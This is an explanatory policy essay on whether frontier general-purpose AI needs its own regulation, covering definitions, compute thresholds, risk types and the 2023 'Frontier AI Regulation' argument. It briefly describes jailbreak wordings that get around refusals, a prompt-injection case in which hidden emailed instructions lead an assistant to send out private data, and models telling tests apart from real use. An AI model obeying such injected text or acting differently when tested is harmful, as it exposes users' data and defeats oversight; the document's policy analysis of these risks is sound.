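# Frontier AI as a separate target for regulation

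## General-purpose AI, frontier AI and the risks in question

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad label for software that does things people would otherwise need intelligence to do. It covers spam filters, programs that mark suspicious shadows on medical scans, and the large models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write software, answer legal questions and find security flaws in code. The question is whether the law should treat all of these as one thing. The main alternative is to give the most capable general-purpose models their own rules, because of the severe harm they might make possible, and to regulate other AI according to its use.

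### Models, systems and generality

An AI model is a trained program that takes an input, such as a sentence or an image, and produces an output. An AI system is a product built around one or more models, with additions such as a chat window, content filters or web access. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, makes the same distinction.

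Two products from the AI company Anthropic show the difference between a model and a system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it to all users. Mythos lacks those safeguards (Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026), and only authorised organisations can use it. Fable and Mythos would therefore count as one object under a rule about models but as two under a rule about systems.

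Developers can also extend what a model does by connecting it to other software. An AI agent, for example, is a system that lets a model operate a computer and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The European Commission expects an agent to contain at least one general-purpose model, and to count as a system because it usually has an interface. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, favours testing the whole system, since a result for the bare model would not show how the product performs. It acknowledges the drawback that the same model then scores higher with better tools, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

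Narrow AI performs one task or a few related tasks, such as playing chess or scoring loans, while general-purpose AI can perform a wide range of tasks. Much of the difference comes from how they are trained. The developer of a narrow model chooses a task and collects examples of it, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model first trains it on an enormous and varied body of text, images or other data, then refines it. People also call a general-purpose model a foundation model because other companies can adapt it to many tasks.

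The European Union's AI Act defines general-purpose AI models by their "significant generality" and their competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts them with a model that only spots faulty components on a production line. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's guidelines exclude models limited to transcribing speech or sharpening images, even when their training exceeded the amount of computation that normally indicates a general-purpose model.

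### Five examples on two axes

How many things a system can do is separate from how well it does them. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, use the two as the axes of a grid. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. Performance, or capability, is how well the system does compared with people. "Emerging" means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and "competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult. The scale then rises through the 90th and 99th percentiles to "superhuman", which means better than everyone. Five examples fall roughly as follows.

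| Example | Generality | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | One task | Competent at that task |
| Tumour detector | One task, or a few kinds of scan | Up to specialist level on those scans |
| Protein-design tool | Many tasks in molecular biology, none outside it | Superhuman at some of them |
| Small downloadable chatbot | Wide | Low on most tasks |
| Leading 2026 model | Very wide | Expert or better on many tasks, but uneven |

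These placements are approximate. Morris and colleagues rate toxicity detectors, which flag abusive comments much as a spam filter flags spam, as competent narrow AI, but they do not place spam filters themselves. The tumour detector's position depends on the product.

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is harder to label as narrow or general-purpose. Morris and colleagues class it as a superhuman narrow system. Bengio and colleagues list a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because models of this kind can take on neighbouring tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing short ring-shaped protein fragments. Both labels are defensible, which suggests that two categories are too few. According to a review of the field, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made the same criticism in *Characterizing AI Agents for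 Alignment and Governance* (2025) and proposed five levels of generality instead.

The small chatbot is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and run it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* mentions eight small models that the Commission's experts used as reference points, each with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. A chatbot of that size will attempt nearly anything a large one will, but it will fail more often. Morris and colleagues rated the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Llama 2 as "emerging", and a small chatbot probably still belongs near that level.

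Claude Fable 5.2 is an example of a model that is both very general and very capable. By Gangwar's account, it performs much better than any earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic reports that before release the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and in 30 hours turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. It can also do tasks that used to require narrow AI. thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model outperformed most systems built specifically to control robots on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. It would still be hard to give the model a single rating, because the scale of Morris and colleagues rates a system by the minimum standard it reaches on most tasks, and the model's most impressive results are little evidence of that minimum.

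High capability is not dangerous in itself. Stockfish, for example, beats every human at chess but threatens nobody. In biology, however, BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the Bengio assessment, reports that 23% of high-performing AI tools have misuse potential. Severe risks can therefore come from fairly specialised tools as well as from systems that are both highly capable and general.

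### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP per second is a different measure, used for the speed of a chip. A common approximation of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text thus needs about 10^23 FLOP, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats as typical for a model of that size. The largest training run known to the research group Epoch AI in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5,000 times as much. Epoch AI estimates that compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó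 GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 graphics processors for 90 to 120 days, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Lawmakers are interested in training compute because more of it has generally meant more capability, and some laws impose extra duties above a compute threshold. But it is an imperfect guide to capability. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from refinement after the initial training and from extra computing while a model is in use, and training compute excludes the latter.

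### Two senses of "frontier"

"Frontier AI" can refer to models at or beyond the current cutting edge (the relative sense) or to any model above a certain level of danger (the risk sense). Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Timothy Fist, of the Center for a New American Security, distinguished these senses in a 2023 post that followed a series of workshops on how to regulate such models. The workshops included supporters and sceptics of regulation, with staff from Microsoft and OpenAI as technical contributors.

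The relative sense of "frontier" is closer to the word's ordinary meaning, and the models it covers keep changing. Sexton (2026) uses it in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a May memo for the think tank Third Way, and names seven frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. None of the seven is among the top three on Epoch AI's capability index that Lee lists in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, after Astra's release that September: GPT-6 Astra (166 points), Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and GPT-5.6 Sol (162). The number of frontier models also depends on how far behind the leaders a model can be and still count. Toner and Fist distinguish a "thin" frontier, which holds only models with unprecedented capabilities or scale, from a "thicker" one that includes systems slightly behind.

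The risk sense is based on the reason for wanting rules. A model qualifies if it could do severe damage, whatever its rivals can do. Often the same model qualifies in both senses. For example, Astra led the index, and AI Central's *Convergent Evolution* reports that it was also the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws without step-by-step human guidance.

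As a model ages, it can leave the frontier in the relative sense and still be a frontier model in the risk sense. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. By late 2026 newer models had overtaken even those that were at the cutting edge when released, but the older models' capabilities had not shrunk. If one of them could help a novice in 2025, which the companies had not shown, it could still do so. The release of a stronger model does not lower that risk, though better defences against pathogens might one day do so.

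A model can also be at the cutting edge without posing a severe risk, if no model built so far is dangerous enough. Toner and Fist described roughly this situation in 2023, when the researchers they cited were worried about systems "not far beyond today's frontier".

A law that uses a relative definition drops old models as new ones appear, while one that uses a risk-based definition keeps them and eventually covers models far behind the best. Toner and Fist thought the relative definition more workable because it would direct attention to the models whose abilities are least certain and help governments see how those models are developing. They left open what to do about narrow models such as AlphaFold, which could pose serious risks in an advanced form.

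### Misuse, loss of control and everyday harms

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. It ranges from scams, blackmail and fake sexual images of real people, all of which Bengio and colleagues describe as well documented, to cyberattacks on essential services and help with making biological or chemical weapons. Criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations. The evidence on weapons is less direct, and it is still hard to say how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, hold back someone who has good instructions.

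Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. This can happen without a malicious user. They also describe a passive version, in which people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for such a scenario but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss.

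Everyday harms are those that AI causes in ordinary use, without an attacker or a system escaping control. For example, a hiring tool might mark down applicants from one ethnic group, a system that reads medical scans might miss a tumour, or a chatbot might invent a legal precedent. Both narrow and general-purpose systems can cause these harms.

For frontier rules, a severe risk is a risk of mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of human control. Statutes often call this "catastrophic risk". The AI Act calls it "systemic risk", a term Bengio and colleagues use instead for the effects of mass adoption on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. Loss of control is always severe by this definition. Misuse is severe only at its upper end, which would include an engineered epidemic or a crippled power grid but not a convincing scam email. Discrimination and error normally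 fall below the threshold, although a refused job or a missed diagnosis can be a disaster for the person concerned, and a biased tool in wide use can wrong many people without causing any single event that a severe-risk law would cover.

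## Why a single rule for everything called AI fits badly

The argument for separate frontier rules starts from the premise that "AI" covers many technologies, which differ in the harm they can do, who makes them and what would prevent the harm. A version of this premise for general readers appeared in a column on Townhall (2026), a conservative American website. The columnist quotes an emergency doctor who points out that people use the same word for an algorithm that flags a nodule on a lung scan, a tool that drafts clinical notes, and the frontier models that prompt warnings about engineered pathogens. The column then argues against any slowdown in medical AI.

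American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators. The primer sorts the harms of AI into six groups: misinformation, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic disruption, security threats and psychological harm. These groups overlap, so a shop that uses AI to set a different price for each customer can invade privacy, overcharge people and discriminate all at once. But laws that address different groups can have little in common. The media have described both Colorado's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53 of 2025 as landmark AI legislation. The Colorado act, as passed, requires developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety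 incidents. Neither law could replace the other, and the institute expects states to need many AI laws instead of one omnibus bill.

### Legal definitions of AI

A law that applied to all AI would normally have to define AI. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 article in the *Wayne Law Review*, Weitzel examined one hundred laws, strategies and international agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Weitzel found them through news reports, policy trackers, law firms' alerts, think tanks and country-by-country searches, and kept only texts specifically about AI that a government or international body had adopted. Weitzel then coded each word of every definition by hand and grouped words with similar meanings, such as "learning" and "adapting". The collection is not a complete or random sample, and one person did the coding, so the resulting percentages describe these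 texts and are only a rough guide to the world's law.

Thirty-two of the hundred texts do not define AI. They include some binding laws and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. The other 68 define it in different ways. The most common element, autonomy or decision-making, appears in 54 of them, the ability to learn or adapt in 46, and some likeness to human beings in 36.

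A quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would cover a dollar-store calculator. Weitzel thinks they would even cover a sundial, because some require little more than an "engineered" system and people design sundials using astronomical principles. That reading is very literal, and regulators are unlikely to adopt it, but the problem is more realistic with ordinary software. Weitzel argues that Microsoft Word meets the definition in the EU AI Act because it suggests how to finish a sentence. But a broad definition does little damage if a law's heavy duties apply only to a narrower class, such as high-risk systems. It becomes burdensome when the same duties apply to everything it covers.

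In 2017 New York's city council, which civil society groups had pressed to act, set up a task force on how the city itself was using AI. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) recounts how its members tried and failed to agree on the scope of "automated decision systems", before the city had imposed any duties. At one hearing, a city agency objected that the proposed definition might include simple calculations, such as formulas in a spreadsheet. By the end of its eighteen-month term, the task force had narrowed its work from addressing how the city used these systems to defining which of them should be subject to oversight. An agency that uses such systems has its own reasons to prefer a narrow definition, which may have influenced the objection. The objection still had merit, because a definition that covers spreadsheet formulas would include those used to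 add up a stationery bill as well as those used to decide who gets a benefit.

Better drafting would only partly solve the problem of defining AI. In a handbook on legal definitions, Aspen Digital describes AI as an "evolving cluster" of techniques, applications and institutional practices, shaped by marketing as well as engineering. Weitzel points to what researchers call the AI effect, in which people stop thinking that a task takes intelligence once a machine can do it. Definitions based on likeness to humans also pick out the wrong machines. ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot whose script fitted on a page and a half, persuaded many users that it was intelligent. Such a definition might therefore cover ELIZA but exclude a much more powerful system that behaved nothing like a person.

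Even with a perfect definition of AI, a single rule would cover things that differ from one another. This is a more serious objection than the difficulty of defining AI. Weitzel concludes that laws aimed directly at AI are unlikely to work because nobody can say what AI is. That seems too strong, since law copes with plenty of vague categories, and courts and regulators settle borderline cases as they come up.

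### Predictive and generative AI

Regulators developed many of their current tools, such as audits and impact assessments, for predictive AI. This category includes much narrow AI, such as a model that learns from past loans to forecast whether a borrower will repay. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) argues that some of these tools lose their value when regulators apply them to generative AI. The paper's term "generative AI" is close to "general-purpose AI" and covers models whose only built-in task is to fill in gaps in their training data, for example by guessing missing words.

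Wang and Barocas identify four differences between predictive and generative AI. The first is the range of uses. Predictive systems for hiring, lending and tenant screening all help someone make a decision about a person, so they raise similar worries about fairness, privacy and explanation. A generative model can do those jobs too, but it can also write a children's story, draft a contract or produce code with a security hole. These uses share technical features, such as the size of the model and the computation that went into it, but no common harm for a rule to address. Wang and Barocas therefore expect general rules for generative AI to be broad but shallow.

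Generative models are also harder to test than models built for one task. The developer of a loan-scoring model can set aside some past loans before training, then check how often the model predicts their outcomes correctly. Another evaluator with the same data and measures should get the same result. With a generative model, it is unclear which task to test. Evaluators use benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning, but a good score may be weak evidence of how the model will perform at a particular company after further training and with that company's instructions.

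The third difference is in the areas of law involved. Generative AI raises problems of copyright, defamation, voice cloning and the possible spread of knowledge about weapons. Copyright lawyers have spent decades on originality and fair use, while specialists in biological and nuclear security work on controlling materials and acting before a danger is certain. A single AI policy could easily be written without the experts who know most about one of these problems.

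Finally, generative AI passes through more companies than predictive AI does. The maker of a predictive tool often works closely with the customer and knows what the tool is for. A general-purpose model may go from its developer to a second company that adapts it, a third that builds it into a product, and a fourth that uses the product. The original developer often cannot foresee how the model will be used, and courts are generally reluctant to hold people liable for what they could not foresee. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes people plan over the phone. Wang and Barocas do not think this excuses the original developers, who are few, have great market power and keep control over the systems they release.

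They mainly advise regulating the uses and effects of AI, and using technical proxies, such as the amount of training compute, sparingly. A proxy can miss a harmful system that needed little compute and catch a harmless one that needed a lot, such as a climate model. It also gives companies a reason to redesign their products to avoid it. The European Union's rules on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA, and seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops fell outside the rules but may have been at least as risky.

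This advice partly conflicts with a focus on the frontier. Wang and Barocas agree that AI is too varied for one rule, but most of their remedies apply to uses, whereas frontier rules apply to a model or its developer before anyone knows how the model will be used. The distinction between predictive and generative AI also doesn't separate frontier models from the rest, because a small downloadable chatbot and Claude Fable 5.2 are both generative.

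### One duty applied to two products

Medical imaging is a good test of a single rule because it has so many narrow AI products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of AI-enabled medical devices authorized for sale in the United States. The version of 4 September 2026 has 1,614 entries, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that most AI-enabled devices fall in the FDA's moderate-risk class. Their makers usually have to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market.

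Suppose a legislature required every AI developer to test whether its product could help someone make a biological weapon. The rule would cover a tool that marks possible tumours on chest scans. The tool takes in an image and returns a mark or a score, so users cannot ask it about pathogens. Its developer would have to file a report explaining this, as would the makers of hundreds of similar tools, and society would learn nothing from the reports. Many of these makers are small players in this market. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) reports that 502 of the 740 companies on the FDA's list up to the end of 2025 had only one device.

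The same test is worth running on a leading general-purpose model, given the doubts that led several developers to add safeguards in 2025. But a single test before release would probably not be enough, because the result can change when someone trains the model further or finds a better way to phrase the request.

Now suppose the legislature instead required every developer to audit its product for bias in decisions. This suits the scan reader well, because an auditor can run it on scans from patients whose diagnoses are known and compare how many tumours it misses in women and men, or in different ethnic groups. The task is fixed, so the results will be useful to any hospital with similar patients and equipment.

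The audit is much less informative for the general-purpose model, because it is unclear which decisions to examine. An auditor could ask the model to rate thousands of job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. That would reveal something about hiring with those instructions, but an employer who wrote different instructions might get different results, and a bank would need its own audit. The audit would also be far too weak as protection against severe risks, because a model could treat every job applicant equally and still explain to anyone how to grow a dangerous virus.

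Neither duty deals with what may be the largest gap in the evidence about medical tools. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study which found that, of 1,357 devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025, only three had been evaluated for outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The usual route to market does not require such studies, so their absence does not mean that the other tools fail. But it suggests that the most useful extra duty for a tumour detector could be to undergo a clinical trial, which would make no sense as a test of everything a general-purpose model can do.

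A legislature could avoid the mismatch by writing the duty in general terms, for example by requiring every developer to test for the serious harms its product might foreseeably cause. Negligence law works in roughly this way and applies to surgeons and lorry drivers alike. But a small company would not know from those words what to do. Regulators would have to issue one set of instructions for scan-reading software and another for general-purpose models, so there would still be separate rules, in the form of guidance.

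The FDA is already considering different treatment for different kinds of AI within medicine. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, suggests that these products may bring risks that other AI devices do not. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists some of the reasons: a generative device may accept open-ended questions, perform several tasks and give varying answers, which makes it hard to confine to its intended use. MedTech Dive reports that there may also be too many possible inputs and outputs to test. The agency has not yet proposed any rules, but according to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, it is considering an assessment modelled on the training and licensing of doctors, with benchmark tests first and then confirmation in clinical conditions.

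Such products already exist. UpDoc (2026), an American company, announced in June that the FDA had cleared its software, which uses language models that deal directly with patients and can adjust insulin doses within limits set by a physician. In November, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced that the FDA had given a "breakthrough" designation to the company's software for drafting radiology reports, which is based on a foundation model. A radiology tool can therefore contain the kind of model that people usually contrast with it. A rule about models might then apply to the model inside a product, while a rule about medical devices applies to the product the hospital buys.

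### The case for common rules

There are also good arguments for a broad rule, because many kinds of AI share traits that cause trouble wherever they occur. O'Shaughnessy emphasises that complex systems are often too opaque for anyone to explain their results, and that both complex and simple systems can repeat the discrimination in historical data. In 2020, after the pandemic forced the cancellation of school exams, UK regulators used an algorithm to work out grades from teachers' assessments and past data. The dispute that followed ended with the resignation of senior civil servants. A law limited to advanced AI would not have covered this algorithm, which used decades-old statistical methods but raised the same concerns about bias as a modern system would. O'Shaughnessy recommends that regulators begin with a broad scope and narrow it only where enforcement requires this or where the harm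 comes from particular complex algorithms.

The grading case is strong evidence against ignoring simple software. It is weaker evidence for a rule about AI, because the students' complaint did not depend on whether the algorithm counted as AI. A rule about automated decisions that affect people's lives, or one about how public bodies award grades, would have covered their complaint.

Narrow laws can also leave gaps between them. The FDA has no authority over software outside the legal definition of a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has excluded from that definition software for running a health care facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle and keeping electronic patient records, along with some programs that advise doctors. A program that decided which patients got the earliest appointments might count as administrative and escape FDA review, though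 a delay could harm a patient as much as a misread scan. Some exclusions are deliberate, and other laws, such as those against discrimination, may still apply. But someone has to check that they do, and a general law would cover cases they miss.

The strongest argument for common rules concerns basic rights. Whether software turns someone down for a job, a loan or a flat, that person has much the same interest in knowing that software was involved, getting an explanation and not suffering discrimination. Wang and Barocas accept this for predictive AI, citing the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, an American policy document that sets out such expectations for automated decisions in any field. Common rules can work here because the systems make the same kind of decision about people. The rules would be very broad without covering everything called AI, and they would apply to a general-purpose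 model whenever someone used it to make such a decision.

A single statute can still cover many kinds of AI, because it can define AI broadly and place different duties on different groups, as the EU AI Act does. Aspen Digital notes that companion terms, such as "deployer", "high-risk system" and "consequential decision", often determine who must do what. Sometimes it may be better for a law not to mention AI at all. Discrimination, unsafe products and deception are older than AI, and a law against them can apply whatever technology is involved.

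### Different aims and different scopes

The right scope for a rule depends on its aim. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) make this point about inclusion criteria, the tests that decide whom a rule covers, in comments published by the Institute for Law & AI on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. A policy against algorithmic discrimination concerns different systems and companies from a policy against cyberattacks, and it involves different costs. Many small start-ups are trying to use AI in health care, where an expensive duty could drive them out, while frontier development involves a few large companies with large and stable investments. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that legislation should more often contain several definitions of the models it covers, so that each requirement can use a suitable one. Weitzel reaches a similar view by asking which mistakes would be worse.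 A law on autonomous weapons should probably err towards covering too much, since a loophole could be deadly, whereas a law on telemarketing can miss a few nuisance calls without serious harm.

None of this shows that the frontier is the right scope for any particular rule. People who accept the premise draw different conclusions from it. The Townhall columnist wants fewer obstacles for medical AI, although a scan reader that cannot help build a weapon may still read scans badly. Wang and Barocas mostly want rules about uses. Arnold and Bernardo want at least some policies to treat foundation models as a separate category. They argue that the risks of the most advanced ones come from the models themselves and cut across sectors, which does not follow from the premise and needs its own evidence.

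Wang and Barocas would accept a rule based on a model's technical properties if three conditions hold: rules about use are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. They think catastrophic harm from generative AI might meet these conditions, since a penalty after an engineered epidemic would come too late. But they note that an attacker with expert advice from a model would still need biological materials, equipment and a laboratory. Supporters of frontier rules therefore have to explain why controls on those things would not be enough.

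## The argument for separate rules at the frontier

Supporters of frontier rules word their case in different ways, but most versions come down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI risks differ in kind and size.
2. Some severe risks arise mainly with the most capable general-purpose models.
3. Rules on uses cannot contain those risks.
4. Regulators can identify the few developers concerned, and those developers can bear the cost of extra duties.
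5. So these models need rules of their own.

### How each premise could be false

Premise 1 would be false if the same duties worked about equally well for all AI, which is hard to believe given how different bias audits are from weapons tests.

Premise 2 depends most on evidence about particular models. It would be false if small or narrow models could cause severe harm as easily as the leading ones, or if even the best models gave attackers little they could not get from textbooks and a search engine.

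Premise 3 would be false if laws on uses, materials and conduct could stop the harm at some other point. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, trace the "risk chain" of a biological weapon. Someone with a harmful intention has to turn it into an idea, then into data such as a genome, then into a living pathogen, which they must grow, test and release. Wang and colleagues think the physical barriers to the later steps, such as the need for a laboratory, probably remain even if AI spreads the knowledge. But they describe how AI could weaken these barriers, for example by finding a route that uses materials nobody controls. Cyberattacks involve fewer physical steps, so this objection to premise 3 is weaker for them.

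Premise 4 would be false if hundreds of companies could train such models, or if officials could not tell which companies were doing so. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues wrote in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that only a handful of systems and developers can be at the frontier at any time, and gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as that year's examples. A compute threshold can keep the number small, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes one that rises over time to do this. But a rising threshold, like a relative definition of the frontier, drops older models whether or not they are safe. Premise 4 also becomes weaker as the cost of reaching a given capability falls.

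Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if rules on developers would reduce the risk enough to justify their costs. Rules that developers could satisfy with paperwork alone would not reduce it enough.

### The 2023 paper and its authors

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the argument at length, and later work builds on it. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies. They included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. According to the paper, authorship did not commit anyone, or their employer, to every claim in it. Companies that build frontier models know a great deal about them, but they could also gain from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. That possible gain is a reason to check the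 argument carefully, but not to think it wrong.

Anderljung and colleagues use "frontier AI" in the risk sense, for highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Because the definition requires only that a model could be dangerous, many of their proposals apply before anyone knows whether it is. They thought no model released by mid-2023 had reached that point, but regulators should assume the next generation might. Some of them preferred the relative sense, since a regulator can apply it without first judging how dangerous a model is.

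Anderljung and colleagues' definition of frontier AI leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones. In one experiment they cite, researchers told a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules, and it found more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would deal with such programs through other laws. Someone who deliberately builds a narrow tool for making poisons has a fairly obvious purpose, and so is easier to hold liable than the developer of a general-purpose model, who may create a similar ability without meaning to.

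### Unexpected capabilities, unreliable safeguards and proliferation

Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why frontier models are harder to regulate than most software. They call the first the "unexpected capabilities problem". While a language model trains, its developer tracks the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power and data, but particular abilities are less predictable. Researchers had reported that as language models got larger, they made almost no progress at unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, then improved sharply. A developer might therefore know quite precisely how far the loss will fall without knowing what the model will be able to do.

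Testing the finished model helps, but nobody can test every task it might perform, and further training or new tools can add abilities after release. Users of earlier models found that asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the answers. Years after GPT-3's release, a user discovered that an odd string of letters made it malfunction.

The "deployment safety problem" is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model they have released. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker may not even need an account. They could email hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant reads their messages, and the assistant might follow the instructions and send out private data. The developer also cannot see the context that makes a request harmful, such as whether a persuasive paragraph will go into a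 company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

The third is the "proliferation problem". In 2023, the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. A capability can spread because the developer publishes the model, because a rival reproduces it, or because someone steals it. Anderljung and colleagues give several examples:

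- Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted it on public websites.
- Google DeepMind had developed Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3 on many tests, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.
- Other researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2 and publish the result.
- A Stanford team spent under $600 on an attempt to recreate ChatGPT by training LLaMA on another OpenAI model's answers, though later research suggested that this method does not match the larger model.

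The authors chose these cases to show that capabilities spread, and warn that they are not necessarily typical.

Each of these problems makes the others worse. A developer cannot design a safeguard against an ability it has not discovered. If it publishes the model and someone discovers the ability a year later, it will be too late to secure the model, because the developer cannot recall the copies, some of which may belong to criminals or hostile governments.

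Anderljung and colleagues therefore want regulation to begin before release. Some of it would begin during development, because someone could steal an unreleased model. The case for regulating before release is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded or force users to add safeguards. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it or add safeguards when someone finds a new danger, so a late discovery may do less damage.

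### Sudden jumps in capability since 2023

Researchers were already arguing about sudden jumps when the 2023 paper came out. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed that many of these jumps were a "mirage" caused by the way researchers scored the models. Suppose a correct answer has ten words and a model gets each word right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*^10, which is about 0.1% when *p* is 0.5, 11% when *p* is 0.8 and 60% when *p* is 0.95. A test that gives no partial credit would therefore show scores near zero and then a steep rise, even though the model was getting steadily better at individual words.

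*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length work on deep learning theory, makes the point more generally. Suppose a model's underlying score is *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, where *s* is its scale and *a* and *b* are constants. The score rises smoothly with scale, but if a test reports only whether *z* is above some pass mark, the result changes from fail to pass all at once.

Anderljung and colleagues gave two replies to this objection. The first was that people often care about pass-or-fail results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. The second was that it is hard to know in advance which smooth measure will predict the result. For example, an answer to a sum could be scored by how close the number is or by how few mistakes the model made in its working, and these two measures could give different forecasts.

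Some later evidence suggests that real jumps do occur. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied language models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size that began from different random values. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. The researchers tracked the probability the model gave to the correct next token, a smooth measure in which a pass mark could not have created a jump. The probability stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. The timing varied from run to run. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the smallest never learned it.

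Baherwani and colleagues also found a likely cause of the jump, which came when the model learned which earlier words to draw on. When they copied this pattern into the version saved just before the jump, it recovered most of the missing performance. However, the largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, and the tasks were very simple. The study also shows that jumps happen during training, not that the next frontier model will surprise its developer.

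Forecasts of average performance have improved. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average results on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Results on individual problems were less regular and sometimes got worse as models grew. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used substitute measures that change more smoothly than test scores. It fitted a curve to the early part of a training run and extended it to about four times the compute. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that forecasts of task performance are still much noisier than forecasts of loss. Models that used similar amounts of compute can perform very differently because of how they are refined after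 initial training.

The clearest break in the overall trend came from reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this feature. On three of the four measures Epoch AI examined, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast, while the fourth showed no acceleration. Anderljung and colleagues had listed step-by-step reasoning among the techniques that could unlock new abilities in an existing model, though they did not predict this change in the trend.

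The 2023 claim therefore holds in a narrower form. Developers can often forecast average performance, but the particular abilities that a regulator worried about weapons needs to know about remain hard to forecast. The case for testing holds even if abilities develop gradually rather than in sudden jumps, because a dangerous ability could still surprise everyone if nobody knew when it would become good enough to use.

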